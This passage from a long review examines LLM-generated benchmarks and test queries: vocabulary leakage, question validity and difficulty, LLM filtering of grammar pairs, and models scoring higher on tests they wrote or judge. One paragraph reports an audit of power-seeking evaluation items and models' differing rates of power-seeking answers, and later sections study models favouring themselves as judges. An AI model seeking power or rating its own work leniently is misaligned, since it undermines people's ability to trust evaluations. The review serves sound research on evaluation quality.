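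Across all five prompts, answer-side concepts made up 7.40% of non-generic concepts and appeared in 97 of the 100 topics. The two controls push this average up, with rates of 8.02% for the excerpts and 10.16% for the terms. The other prompts, which are closer to how someone would generate a test, average about 6.2%:

| Prompt | Average intrusion rate | Queries with at least one answer-side concept |
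|---|---|---|
| Avoid unsupported concepts | 6.28% | 20.7% |
| Plain | 6.84% | 33.5% |
| Write as an expert | 5.60% | 41.5% |

The expert prompt has the lowest rate of answer-side concepts but the largest number of affected queries. Its queries are longer, so each answer-side concept is a smaller share of the total. The share of affected queries is probably more useful to a test maker, who has to decide whether to keep each query.

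With the plain prompt, the models were given no documents, yet their rate was about two thirds of the rate when they were given the documents' key terms. Hiding the documents from the generator therefore does not solve the problem, because a model has learned much of the relevant vocabulary in training. How much of that vocabulary appears depends mainly on the topic, which accounts for about 67% of the variation in average rates. These rates range from 0% to 17.2%. The choice of model and the choice of prompt each account for under 1% of the variation.

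### Human checks and circularity

The rate depends on the researchers' thresholds. It fell from 6.2% to 1.9% when they counted only the ten most characteristic terms of the relevant documents instead of 200. They therefore had three annotators check whether the program had flagged the right concepts. The annotators looked at 220 flagged concepts, each with its query and backstory, and decided where an ordinary searcher would have got the concept.

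They judged that 45.5% of the concepts would require research. This is the method's strict precision, and it fell short of the 50% threshold the researchers had set in advance. The relaxed precision, which also counts concepts a searcher might know from personal experience, was 68.2%. The remaining concepts were either common knowledge (about 22% of the sample) or in the backstory after all (9.5%), often as separate words that the program had failed to combine. If the sample is representative of all flagged concepts, the overall rate of 7.40% falls to about 5.0% by the relaxed standard and 3.4% by the strict one.

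The researchers argue that concepts from personal experience and common knowledge can also break the boundary, because people who know a term may not think to use it in a first query. This is plausible, but the main evidence is that no worker used the term, which is already part of the definition.

The same circularity affects any comparison between people and models. A concept counts as answer-side only if no worker used it, so the workers' own intrusion rate is zero by definition. The 7.40% is therefore not evidence that models use answer-side concepts more often than people do, and *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* does not claim that it is. The paper compares intrusion rates across prompts, models and topics, and the definition does not bias those comparisons.

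The label also depends on which workers took part. When the researchers let a concept count as answer-side even if one worker had used it, the number of flagged concepts rose by about 13%. Each added concept would have counted under the original rule if that one worker had not taken part. Researchers could get a human baseline by setting aside some of the workers, defining the zones with the rest, and counting how often the program flags the queries of those set aside.

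The kind of person matters as well as the number. *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* cites research in which experts were 50% more likely than novices to search with technical vocabulary. A nurse might well type "variant CJD" without having read anything first. A test for medical staff should include such queries, but a zone system built on crowd workers would flag them as errors.

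The annotators partly remove this circularity, because they saw only the backstory, the query and the concept, and judged what an ordinary person would know. LLMs could not replace them. Of the concepts that people had marked as needing research, six models classified 16% to 32% as common knowledge. The models agreed closely with one another (Cohen's kappa up to 0.79) but much less with the human annotators (0.21 to 0.37). Models appear to treat their own knowledge as common knowledge, which would also explain why they put terms that need research in queries.

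### Effects on single queries and on averages

To measure how much answer-side concepts affect retrieval, the researchers deleted them from 14,755 queries and ran the shortened queries through three retrievers. The nDCG for the top ten results fell from 0.165 to 0.117 for queries with one such concept, and from 0.208 to 0.116 for queries with two or more. Because any deletion can hurt a query, the researchers also removed the same number of other content words at random. Deleting the answer-side concepts hurt retrieval more, by about a third of a standard deviation. Replacing them with equally rare terms that people had used recovered only part of the loss.

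Yet across all queries, the intrusion rate predicts very little of the variation in nDCG. A statistical model that used only the type of prompt accounted for 0.9% of that variation, and adding the intrusion rate raised this to 2.1%. The gain stayed below 2 percentage points with every retrieval system tested.

A clear effect on one query can nearly vanish in the total, partly because only about 32% of the queries from the three ordinary prompts contain an answer-side concept. The effect can also raise or lower nDCG, which fell slightly when the researchers added a rare answer-side concept to queries that had none.

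Missing relevance labels also make the comparison harder to interpret. Assessors had labelled 91% of the top-ten documents for human queries, but only 59% for the plain prompt's queries. Since nDCG treats an unlabelled document as irrelevant, an LLM query can lose points for retrieving a relevant document that no assessor labelled. With BM25, human queries scored 0.203 on nDCG, against 0.161 for the plain prompt's queries. The order reverses on bpref, a measure that allows for unlabelled documents, with 0.169 for the human queries and 0.213 for the LLM's. Alaofi and colleagues had found the same problem in 2023, when about a third of the documents in GPT-3.5's top-ten pools had no label, compared with 13% in the human pool.

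The small share of variance is reassuring about the average score, but less so about comparisons between systems. All three retrievers in the deletion test match words, and the neural system used elsewhere in the study only reordered BM25's results, so no dense retriever that searches the whole collection was tested. If answer-side terms help word-matching systems more than dense ones, these experiments would not have detected it.

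### Prompting and filtering

Telling the models to avoid unsupported concepts, with an example of how to do so, reduced the share of queries containing an answer-side concept from 33.5% to 20.7%. The instruction requires the model to judge what an ordinary person knows, and the annotation test suggests that models are bad at this. They could follow the instruction once they no longer had to identify which concepts it covered. When the researchers listed the concepts to avoid for each of 40 difficult topics, 94.9% of the new queries contained none of them.

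Filtering also avoids relying on the model's judgement. The researchers took several hundred existing queries per topic from the three ordinary prompts and selected those with the fewest answer-side concepts. This brought the count to zero in 99 of 100 topics and reduced the average intrusion rate from 6.23% to 0.06%. The drop is less surprising given that the filter applies the same rule as the measurement and about two thirds of the queries already had no flagged concepts. Five candidates per topic were enough to find a query with no flagged concepts for 95% of topics.

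Selecting only for clean queries lowered nDCG from 0.176 to 0.157. Also requiring vocabulary common among the human workers raised it to 0.174. A larger obstacle is that the filter needs many human queries for each topic, and the researchers know of no other public collection with as many as UQV100. A team with a hundred human queries per topic could test on those instead. For a new topic with no human queries, neither the filter nor the list of concepts to avoid is available in this form.

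### Vocabulary copied from the source

A generator that writes questions from a document can also copy the document's words. Copying is easier to detect than an answer-side concept because it only requires comparing the question with its source. The copied words may be ordinary ones that any searcher might know, but the retriever still gets an advantage when the question and the passage share them.

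Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch (2026), in *FORMBENCH*, measured this advantage on a benchmark built from patents for mixtures such as coatings, cosmetics and adhesives. Claude Sonnet 4 had written each question from a passage, with instructions that two similar passages should not answer it. GPT-4o then rewrote 1,500 questions, in up to three rounds, to remove words they shared with their source passages. This reduced the average share of a question's vocabulary that also appeared in its source from 0.687 to 0.264, with rare words weighted more heavily than common ones.

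The table shows nDCG for the top ten results. The fine-tuned model had trained on other questions from the same benchmark.

| Retriever | Original questions | One rewrite | Overlap cut to 75% or less | Overlap cut to 50% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.3765 | 0.2937 | 0.1348 | 0.0853 |
| Qwen3, not fine-tuned | 0.2381 | 0.2203 | 0.1550 | 0.1229 |
| Qwen3, fine-tuned | 0.4149 | 0.3721 | 0.2665 | 0.2161 |

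After the questions were rewritten, BM25 lost 77% of its score and dropped from third place to sixth among the systems tested. The fine-tuned Qwen3 model scored only 1.1 times as high as BM25 on the original questions, but 2.5 times as high on the rewritten ones. A team choosing between them on the original questions might well have picked BM25, since it is simpler and faster.

Nobody has checked whether the rewritten questions kept their meaning, and some of them probably lost information. If "polyethylene glycol 400" becomes "a water-soluble polymer", no retriever can determine which polymer the question is about. The neural models with useful scores also lost 43% to 52%, which suggests that rewriting lowers scores substantially for reasons unrelated to exact word matching. A similar loss would have left BM25 at about 0.20, but it fell to less than half of that, so its reliance on shared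 words must explain much of the additional loss.

The original questions provide evidence that does not depend on rewriting. Venugopal and colleagues sorted them by their overlap with the source. BM25 scored 0.1920 on the quarter with the least overlap and 0.5076 on the quarter with the most. Other differences between these groups, such as how specific the questions are, could contribute to the gap, but the result agrees with the DataMorgana experiment described earlier, in which scores dropped sharply when questions avoided the document's vocabulary.

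Chemists who search patents may know the exact name of an ingredient and type it, so removing every word a question shares with its answer could make a test less realistic. Only queries from working chemists would show how much overlap is realistic, and Venugopal and colleagues list questions written by such chemists as the next step for the benchmark.

### Human authors who read the documents first

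People copy vocabulary too. Kolluru and Sportsman (2026), in *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries*, describe a search tool for a library of 690 skills, instruction files that an AI agent loads as needed. They first tested the tool on 37 queries they had written while reading the library. They then used 117 queries from another team, which had avoided the wording of the skills' descriptions and used an automatic check to reject any query that repeated it.

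| Retriever | Hit@5, written while reading | Hit@5, wording avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword (BM25) | 0.946 | 0.504 |
| Hybrid | 0.946 | 0.735 |

Both retrievers found the right skill for 35 of the team's own 37 queries, but the hybrid one led by 23 points on the other team's queries. People who have just read a skill's description tend to reuse its words in their queries, so a keyword search finds the skill almost as easily as if they had named it.

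The comparison has a weakness, because the second set does not reword the needs in the first. It comes from different authors and includes queries that describe a symptom without naming the task, which are harder for other reasons. It may also underestimate keyword search by excluding every query that uses the words in a description, since real users sometimes type those words. The true figure for this library could lie anywhere between 0.504 and 0.946. Still, the first set shows that replacing the LLM with a human author does not remove the bias if the author has the documents open. The workers who wrote the UQV100 queries saw only a backstory, so they could not copy wording from the documents.

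When a generator has to see the document, explicit rules against copying can work well. *OBLIQ-IR* (Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) generated queries to train a retriever to find documents by features such as writing style or method of proof. An LLM first described the relevant feature of a document in abstract terms, then wrote a query from the document and that description, with instructions to avoid the document's names and rare words. Names still appeared in 1.7% to 6.4% of the queries. Like the lists of concepts to avoid, this rule concerns words the model can see, so it does not depend on a guess about what people know. The paper also measured how much the queries overlapped with their source documents, and on three of four tasks the overlap was similar to that of queries in the benchmark the retriever was being trained for. A test maker could run the same comparison against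 a small set of real users' questions and aim to match their overlap rather than minimize it.

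## Validity and difficulty of generated questions

A generated question can sound like one a real person would ask and still be a poor test item. Suppose a library is comparing AI assistants with the question "How long do I have to return a recalled book?" The question is useless if the answer key says ten days when the library allows seven. Even with the right key, it may not test whether an assistant can find the right page, because an assistant can answer from memory if most libraries allow seven days. And if every assistant answers correctly, the question doesn't help the library choose between them.

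A question separates two models only if one gets it right and the other gets it wrong. Ten models make 45 pairs. A question that five of them answer correctly separates 5 × 5 = 25 of those pairs, one that nine answer correctly separates 9, and one that all ten answer correctly separates none. A reader can check a question's answer key by looking at that question alone, but measuring its difficulty requires several models to try answering it.

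### Generated versions of CondaQA and DROP

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had an LLM rebuild two human-written reading tests, CondaQA and DROP. In both, a model answers questions about Wikipedia passages. CondaQA tests reasoning about negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. CondaQA uses the same question with several versions of a passage. In one passage, a man loses nearly all his possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could still play the guitar. An edited version moves the guitar to the list of things destroyed, so a model that understands the exception should change its answer.

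GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new questions and edits. It did badly with the human writers' instructions, so the researchers broke the task into steps, had the model write eight questions per passage, and filtered them with further LLM calls. One author read 16 outputs from each promising prompt, then at least 100 from the best one. In these larger samples, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid, meaning they met the original guidelines. For edits, the figures ranged from 65.0% to 98.2%. The best DROP prompt had scored 100% on its first 16 outputs. A prompt with a true rate of 88.7% would do that about one time in seven, so 16 outputs are too few for a reliable estimate of validity.

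Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared generated questions with human-written ones and rated the generated ones valid slightly more often (64.5% vs. 58.1% on CondaQA and 81.2% vs. 78.1% on DROP). Gill and colleagues think the generated questions were simpler and kept closer to the guidelines. However, validity is hard to judge. The published figures imply that, on the 31 generated CondaQA questions in this comparison, the researchers' verdicts matched one author's no more often than expected by chance.

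To measure difficulty, Gill and colleagues asked three people to answer each generated question that one author had found valid. They kept a question if two of the three agreed, so the answer keys came from people. The table shows accuracy for CondaQA and, for DROP, a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words. Both are out of 100.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
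|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.9 | 79.7 | 61.7 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o | 70.5 | 78.3 | 62.8 | 83.9 |
| o3-mini | 68.5 | 83.4 | 75.2 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5 | 80.3 | 73.2 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.2 | 81.7 | 71.9 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 | 81.4 | 52.8 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.5 | 78.3 | 57.1 | 77.9 |

On average, the models scored 9 points higher on the generated CondaQA questions and 20 points higher on the generated DROP questions than on the human-written versions. But Gemini and Llama did better on the human-written CondaQA questions when they had to answer correctly for all four versions of a passage.

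The DROP gap probably overstates how much easier LLM-written questions are than human-written ones. DROP's human writers had to produce questions that an older model could not answer, but GPT-4 Turbo did not. The human sample is also unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 62.8 on it but 83.1 on 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, almost the same as its 83.9 on the generated ones. Gill and colleagues found no such discrepancy on CondaQA, so the smaller gap there is better evidence that generated questions are easier, although it comes from only 59 generated questions.

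On DROP, the models rank almost the same on the human and generated questions, with only Claude and Gemini swapping places. The ranking changes much more on CondaQA, where Llama leads on the human questions and o3-mini on the generated ones, and only 9 of the 21 pairs of models are in the same order on both. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated questions are not yet reliable even for comparing models. But six of the seven models are within 6.4 points of one another on the human questions, and a score based on 59 questions has a standard error of about 6 points, so much of the reordering could be noise.

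It is unclear why the generated questions are easier. The human CondaQA questions are considerably longer, and Gill and colleagues suggest that human writers are more creative. They also suggest that their detailed prompts and filters may have made the questions more valid but also easier.

### Differences that single questions do not show

The researchers who compared items side by side saw nothing wrong with questions that turned out to be easier for most models. Suppose 60% of the questions librarians write about lending require combining two rules, and only 40% of the generated ones do. If the questions differ in no other way, someone who sees one at a time can do no better than guess "librarian" whenever it combines two rules, and will be right 60% of the time. With equal numbers from each source, the best possible accuracy on a single question is

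(1 + D) / 2,

where D is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Here D is 0.2. With 100 questions from each source, the counts would be about 60 and 40, a gap nearly three times its standard error. Every generated question could therefore pass inspection while the test as a whole has too few of the harder kind.

Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, looked for such a difference in undergraduate game theory. They collected problems from instructors at five American universities and had GPT-5 write others, using either a short prompt or a long one that told it to evade detection. Another model rewrote all the problems in a uniform style and solved them. The 67 human judges were economics PhD students and undergraduates who had taken game theory. Each judged whether a human or a machine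 had written each of 40 problems, and earned 50 cents for every correct answer. Their average accuracy was 50.9%, and individual scores varied about as much as they would if everyone had guessed at random.

Golub and colleagues then pooled all 2,680 answers. They shuffled the "human" and "GPT-5" labels 10,000 times, and only 1.4% of the shuffles matched the judges' answers as well as the true labels did (p = 0.014). They conclude that judges can collectively detect a difference that no individual can.

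This test is weaker than it looks because its baseline is too low. Shuffled labels matched 48.8% of the answers on average, but a judge who guesses should get 50%, since half of the problems each judge could receive were human-written. The discrepancy probably comes from pooling three experimental conditions. Human problems made up only 40% of the combined pool (counting a problem shown with and without its solution as two), and judges answered "human" 56% of the time, so shuffled labels would match 0.56 × 0.40 + 0.44 × 0.60 = 48.8% of the time. Against a baseline of 50%, an accuracy of 50.9% is indistinguishable from guessing, and none of the three conditions reached significance on its own. Judges who saw the solutions and felt at least moderately confident were right 53.4% of the time, about two standard errors above guessing, which hints at some real detection.

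A simple statistical classifier gives better evidence that the two sets differ. Golub and colleagues gave it nine countable features, such as the numbers of words and equations. On problems it had not seen in training, it identified the source 70.0% of the time for the long prompt and 66.7% for the short one. The most consistent clue was the length of the solution relative to the problem. The instructors' problems were shorter than those from the long prompt, averaging 149 words against 188, but their solutions were about as long, averaging 293 words against 299.

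The study did not measure whether either set of problems was harder or taught students more. The classifier may also have learned quirks of these two prompts that a different prompt would remove. The long prompt told GPT-5 to imitate a human, but the classifier identified its problems more easily than the other prompt's.

### A 2024 audit of safety questions

Other researchers found much larger differences in 2024, when they audited the model-written evaluations that Ethan Perez and colleagues had published two years earlier. They examined a subset of about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 topics, such as whether an AI system seeks power. People wrote about a third of them, and a language model wrote the rest. If both sets measure the same tendency, a model should answer them similarly. Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the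 model-written ones. Across all the topics, the gap averaged 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5.

Some items had obvious faults. A few answer choices contained hints such as "(CORRECT)", some items had no question, and some questions appeared more than ten times. The auditors also found that the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were entirely reversed. A reversed key turns a rate of 12% into 88%, so the largest gap might partly result from this error.

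Other differences appeared only in the set as a whole. The auditors had trouble telling individual human-written and model-written questions apart, but a simple classifier that used numerical representations of their meaning separated the power-seeking questions almost perfectly. An LLM grader gave the model-written questions an average of 8.1 out of 10 and the human-written ones 7.2. So high ratings for individual questions did not ensure that the two groups measured the same thing.

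The auditors reduced the gap in answers to two or three points with a newer generator, but only after they also told it which topics the human questions covered. This suggests that the original generated questions differed from the human ones in subject matter as well as quality. The human questions may have missed important topics, so they are not necessarily the better measure. The original generator dates from 2022, and later models are unlikely to make many of its cruder errors.

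### BenchMaker's ten criteria

Yuan and colleagues propose ten criteria for assessing a question generator, instead of judging questions one at a time. They used the criteria to develop BenchMaker, the generator described earlier.

| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Validity | Correct answer keys; relevance to the requested skill |
| Diversity | Variety in wording, in meaning, and in which models get each question right |
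| Difficulty | Accuracy of the difficulty labels; error rate on the hardest questions |
| Whole benchmark | Agreement with a human benchmark; stability when the request is reworded; time and cost |

An LLM judge scores the answer keys. On MATH, a human-made benchmark whose keys should all be right, the judge gave lower scores to longer and harder questions. That link disappeared once Yuan and colleagues controlled for the length of the judge's reasoning, so they adjust the scores for that length. They also checked 80 BenchMaker questions by hand and found six (7.5%) to be faulty, three with wrong keys and three that were confusing. The LLM judge flagged five questions, but only three of them were among those six.

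Asking a generator for harder questions had almost no effect on how hard they were. In the language-understanding task, the correlation between requested and actual difficulty was 0.037. The model's own ratings of its questions' difficulty had a correlation of 0.089 with actual difficulty. The correlation was 0.415 when the researchers had the model answer each question several times and estimated difficulty by how often its answer differed from the answer key.

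A model's answer can differ from the key because the question is hard or because the key is wrong. In mathematics, the tested models' error rate on the hardest questions fell from 0.548 to 0.434 as Yuan and colleagues added steps to correct the keys, so wrong keys had probably caused some of the apparent difficulty. When they then pushed the generator towards harder questions, the error rate rose to 0.650, about the same as on the human benchmark. But the score for correct keys fell from 0.987 to 0.922, so wrong keys may also account for part of that increase.

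Yuan and colleagues argue that a moderate number of bad keys need not upset a ranking. Let K be the share of questions with random keys, θ a model's accuracy on the sound questions, and p the chance that it matches a random key. Its expected score is

(1 − K) × θ + K × p.

If p is the same for two models, it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The measured gap is then (1 − K) times the true gap, with the same sign. With K at 7.5%, a true gap of 4 points becomes 3.7, so detecting it takes somewhat more questions. This does not hold if one model is more likely than another to share the generator's mistakes, as the generator itself probably would be.

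### Filtering with an LLM

BenchMaker and the method of Gill and colleagues both use an LLM to remove bad questions. If the LLM has the same weaknesses as the models being tested, it may remove good questions that those models would get wrong. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) measured this effect on grammar tests.

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, one meant to be acceptable and the other not. A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Tang and Qu used 348 English pairs from the BLiMP benchmark, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs from QFrBLiMP, each judged by 12 native speakers. They count a label as unsupported if no more than half of the people chose the sentence labeled acceptable, which was the case for 19 English and 112 French pairs. These labels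 aren't necessarily wrong, because speakers of different dialects may disagree.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna checked every pair in two ways. In forced choice, the LLM picked the better sentence, and the researchers flagged the pair if it picked the unintended one. In rating, it scored each sentence separately from 1 to 5, and they flagged the pair unless the intended sentence scored higher. They compared the LLMs with panels of one, three and five people, using the remaining people's votes as the standard. The results for English were:

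| Checker | Agreement with the human majority | Share of unsupported labels caught |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.869 | 0.47 |
| Five people | 0.934 | 0.44 |
| LLMs, forced choice | 0.937–0.953 | 0.09–0.20 |
| LLMs, rating | 0.812–0.901 | 0.38–0.52 |

The forced-choice LLMs had higher agreement than a panel of five people, but high agreement is weak evidence that a checker can find bad labels. Only 19 of the 348 labels are unsupported, so a checker that approved every label without reading the sentences would agree with the majority on about 94.5% of the pairs and catch none of the 19.

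One person also flags many pairs that other people accept, and only 16% of the pairs that a single person flagged had unsupported labels. The F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), combines this precision (P) with recall (R), the share of unsupported labels caught. One person scores 0.239, three people score 0.331, and the best LLM, Gemini with ratings, scores 0.254. English has so few unsupported labels that the gap between Gemini and the three-person panel could be due to chance. Forced choice also did better in French, where the LLMs caught 38% to 46% of unsupported labels and one person caught 50%. When the LLMs were shown the intended label and asked whether native speakers would agree with it, they did at best about as well as one person.

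### Which pairs the filter removes

Tang and Qu then tested ten open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on all the pairs. They had chosen Gemini's ratings as the main filter before running the models. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the models were 18.9 points less accurate on those the filter flagged than on those it accepted (95% interval 15.8 to 22.1). This gap was in the same direction for all 70 combinations of tested model and checker.

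In one French pair, a painter makes good use of "les matériaux" (materials) in one sentence and "les médiums" in the other. The first is the intended answer, and 92% of the native speakers preferred it. All seven checkers (the three LLMs with each method, plus a majority vote of the forced-choice answers) flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models got it right. Deleting the pair would remove a question that native speakers find easy and most of the models fail.

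Removing every pair the main filter flagged raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random left it unchanged. The ranking of the ten models barely changed (Kendall's tau was 0.87 or higher). This filter therefore mainly makes all the models look better at grammar than they are.

People also disagree more about hard pairs, so a human filter might have a similar effect. Tang and Qu tested this after seeing the main result. The pairs that one person flagged but other people supported were 13.7 points harder for the models than the rest. When the filter was the majority of three people, the gap was 21.7 points. Forced-choice LLMs flagged about as many pairs as three people did, but the pairs they flagged were 27.5 to 32.2 points harder. The main filter's gap in this comparison was 19.5 points, larger than for one person but no larger than for three.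 Some of the 18.9 points therefore reflects ordinary difficulty, and the forced-choice results are stronger evidence that LLMs share the tested models' particular blind spots.

Directly comparing the filtered benchmarks also gave mixed results. In French, every model scored higher on the benchmark filtered by the LLM than on the one filtered using human votes, by 3.4 points on average. In English, where the LLM filter removed only 31 pairs, the average scores were the same.

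Tang and Qu repeated the experiment on 756 Dutch pairs, fixing the prompts, the filter and the criteria for success before they saw any results. The pairs that the filter flagged but people supported were 13.4 points harder (interval 5.4 to 21.1), and filtering raised scores by 1.6 points more than random removal did. The evidence of a difference from human filtering was weaker than in the original experiment. For all seven checkers, LLM-flagged pairs were harder than those flagged by a single human rater, but the difference was statistically clear for only one. The LLM and human filters also produced nearly identical average scores. The Dutch results confirm that LLM filtering removes hard, sound pairs, but not that it inflates scores more than human filtering does.

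Tang and Qu suggest that the checkers and the tested models prefer the same sentences because they learned from similar text, but they did not test this explanation. They also did not test models larger than 9 billion parameters, which may fail on different pairs. An LLM filter has more to check in a question with a factual answer than in a choice between two sentences, so the size of the effect may differ in other kinds of benchmark.

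They advise sending flagged pairs to human reviewers instead of deleting them. In French, reviewers would check 426 pairs instead of 1,693, and could keep the 341 that native speakers support, which are the hardest for the models. Reviewers would still miss 27 of the 112 unsupported labels, because the filter never flagged those pairs.

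## Why models score higher on questions they wrote

Even sound, difficult questions can favour the model that wrote them. Writer self-bias is the extra score a model gets on a benchmark whose questions or answer key it produced. Suppose the library asks the model behind one of its candidate assistants to write the test. The model may choose lending rules it handles well and wording it can easily interpret. If it misreads the recall rule and records "ten days" as the answer, it will probably make the same mistake when it takes the test. The judge will then mark it right and mark an assistant that correctly answers "seven days" wrong.

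### Separating self-bias from difficulty

Some models write easier questions than others, so comparing a model's score on its own questions with its score on other models' questions is not enough to measure self-bias. In *You Really Didn't Get That?*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) had eight models write questions about indirect and playful Chinese online comments. After people checked the questions, the models answered their own and one another's. Claude Opus 4.7 got 90% of its own questions right and 60% of the others', but the other seven models averaged 87% on Claude's questions, so those questions were easy for nearly all the models. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on its own questions, where the other models averaged only 78%, so difficulty explains less of its advantage. Kimi K2.6 scored 32% on its own questions, where the other models averaged 70%. The published scores contain odd repetitions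 (four models have exactly 88.65% on GPT-5.5's questions), so individual figures may be unreliable.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, correct for difficulty by comparing each model with a group of reference models. A model's relative performance on a test is

R(M, test) = (score of M) / (average score of the reference models),

and its self-bias is

B(M) = R(M, M's own test) − R(M, human-made test).

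For example, suppose a model scores 80% on its own test and the reference models average 64%. Its relative performance is 80 / 64 = 1.25. On a human-made test, it scores 66% and the reference models average 60%, which gives 1.10. The difference, 0.15, is its self-bias. If the model had kept its 10% lead from the human-made test, it would have scored 70.4% on its own test, so writing the test gained it 9.6 points. Its raw scores differ by 14 points, but part of that difference is because its own test is easier for every model.

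Yuan and colleagues had seven models write tests with BenchMaker, a test generator the team had built earlier, and used MATH and MMLU-Pro as the human-made tests. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

The human baselines, MATH and MMLU-Pro, are public, so models may have seen their questions in training. Contamination raises a model's relative performance on the human test, which hides some of its self-bias and makes the other models' self-bias look larger. A statistical test found signs of contamination in two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. That test predicts a model's score on the human benchmark from its scores on generated ones, so a bias in the generated questions could look like contamination.

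The average self-bias figures are more reliable than those for single models. Because the same seven models served as the reference group, their relative performances on any one test average exactly 1. Contamination therefore shifts self-bias from one model to another but does not change the averages of 0.103 and 0.058.

### Style, subject and wrong answer keys

Yuan and colleagues considered three possible sources of self-bias. A model may understand its own style better, choose subjects it is good at, or repeat its own mistakes. To isolate each source, they combined the model's contribution with human questions or answer keys and measured how much the model's relative performance rose above the human baseline.

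| Source | Questions | Answer key | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Human-written, reworded by the model | Human | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |
| Subject | Model-written, reworded by o3-mini | o3-mini | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Wrong keys | Human-written | The model's | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |
| Total self-bias | Model-written | The model's | 0.1032 | 0.0575 |

Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the self-bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong answer keys. These percentages are shares of the sum of three effects, which exceeds the total self-bias by a third in mathematics and a fifth in language understanding. This may be because the effects overlap, or because a model mislabels human-written questions more often than its own. The evidence that wrong keys matter most is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact percentages.

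The figures for bias from a question's subject are the least certain. Isolating this source requires people to reword and answer every generated question. That was impractical across so many settings, so OpenAI's o3-mini did this instead. Any mistakes it made became part of the answer key, and its wording may have favored the two OpenAI models among the seven.

Models tend to score higher against answer keys they wrote because they are more likely to repeat their own answers than to match another model's. Suppose one model picks answer A 80% of the time and B otherwise, while another picks A 40% of the time and B otherwise. If the first model writes the key and then answers the question again, its answer matches the key with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. For the second model, the probability is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If one model writes the key and the other answers, the probability is 0.8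 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44.

For T models, let E₁ be the average accuracy when each model uses its own key, and E₂ the average over all combinations of key writer and answerer. If pᵢ(y) is the probability that model i gives answer y, then

E₁ − E₂ = (1 / 2T²) × Σ (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²,

summed over all pairs of models i and j and all answers y. Squares cannot be negative, so E₁ is never lower than E₂. The correct answer does not appear in the formula, because a model's accuracy on its own key depends only on how consistently it answers. A model that always gives the same answer scores 100%, even if that answer is wrong.

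The proof holds on average, so a single model can still score higher on a key it didn't write. A model that picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time matches its own key 52% of the time. It would match a key in which every answer is A 60% of the time.

### Tests with independent answer keys

If wrong keys cause most writer self-bias, it should shrink when the answers don't come from the writer. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari et al., 2026) provides some support. Three models from different companies wrote 1,800 code-completion tasks. A program ran each completion against hidden tests, and two people reviewed every task. Models did not do significantly better on tasks written by a model from the same company, and their rankings on the three writers' tasks correlated at 0.91 or more. But the writers were all older than the nine models tested, so no model answered its own questions. The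 result is evidence against a large advantage on tasks from the same company's model, but only indirect evidence about writer self-bias.

Taking the answers from an outside source doesn't always remove a model's advantage on questions it wrote. For the wine benchmark *OenoBench*, Khudov (2026) collected facts from government registries, journals and Wikipedia, then had five models write most of the multiple-choice questions from those facts. Anthropic's models still scored 9 to 10 points higher on Claude's questions than on the rest. OpenAI's models showed no clear difference, and Google's scored 6 to 10 points lower on Gemini's questions. These differences aren't adjusted for difficulty. Gemini's questions were harder for every model, which explains why Google's models scored lower on them. Claude's questions were easier only for Anthropic's models, and Khudov suspects the reason is a trace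 of Claude's style.

The most direct test is to change the writer and keep everything else the same. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a benchmark for LLM judges. Each item has two conversations, one with a planted flaw, and the judge has to identify the worse conversation, the turn with the flaw and its type. When GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations, it ranked second of 21 judges and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. When Claude wrote them from the same documents and prompts, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Claude rose to third. The exact ranks are uncertain because the second version had only 107 usable pairs, compared with 652 in the first, and no human audit. But both models moved in the direction expected from self-bias, while the other 19 stayed in nearly the same order.

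*EpiQAL* (2026), a benchmark of epidemiology questions, reports that 13 models kept largely the same order when a second model wrote questions from a sample of 50 articles. The order also held without models from either writer's family, so neither writer's advantage on its own questions explains the agreement. *EpiQAL* calls this check preliminary.

### Models that write, translate and judge

Translation has no single correct answer, so an LLM often both writes the test and scores the translations. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with relatively little training data: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote the text rated each translation from 1 to 6. The researchers then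 ranked the translations of each text by rating, with 1 as the best rank and ties allowed.

Self-bias here is the average rank a model gives itself minus the average rank its two peers give it, so a negative figure means the model favours itself.

| Model ranked | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
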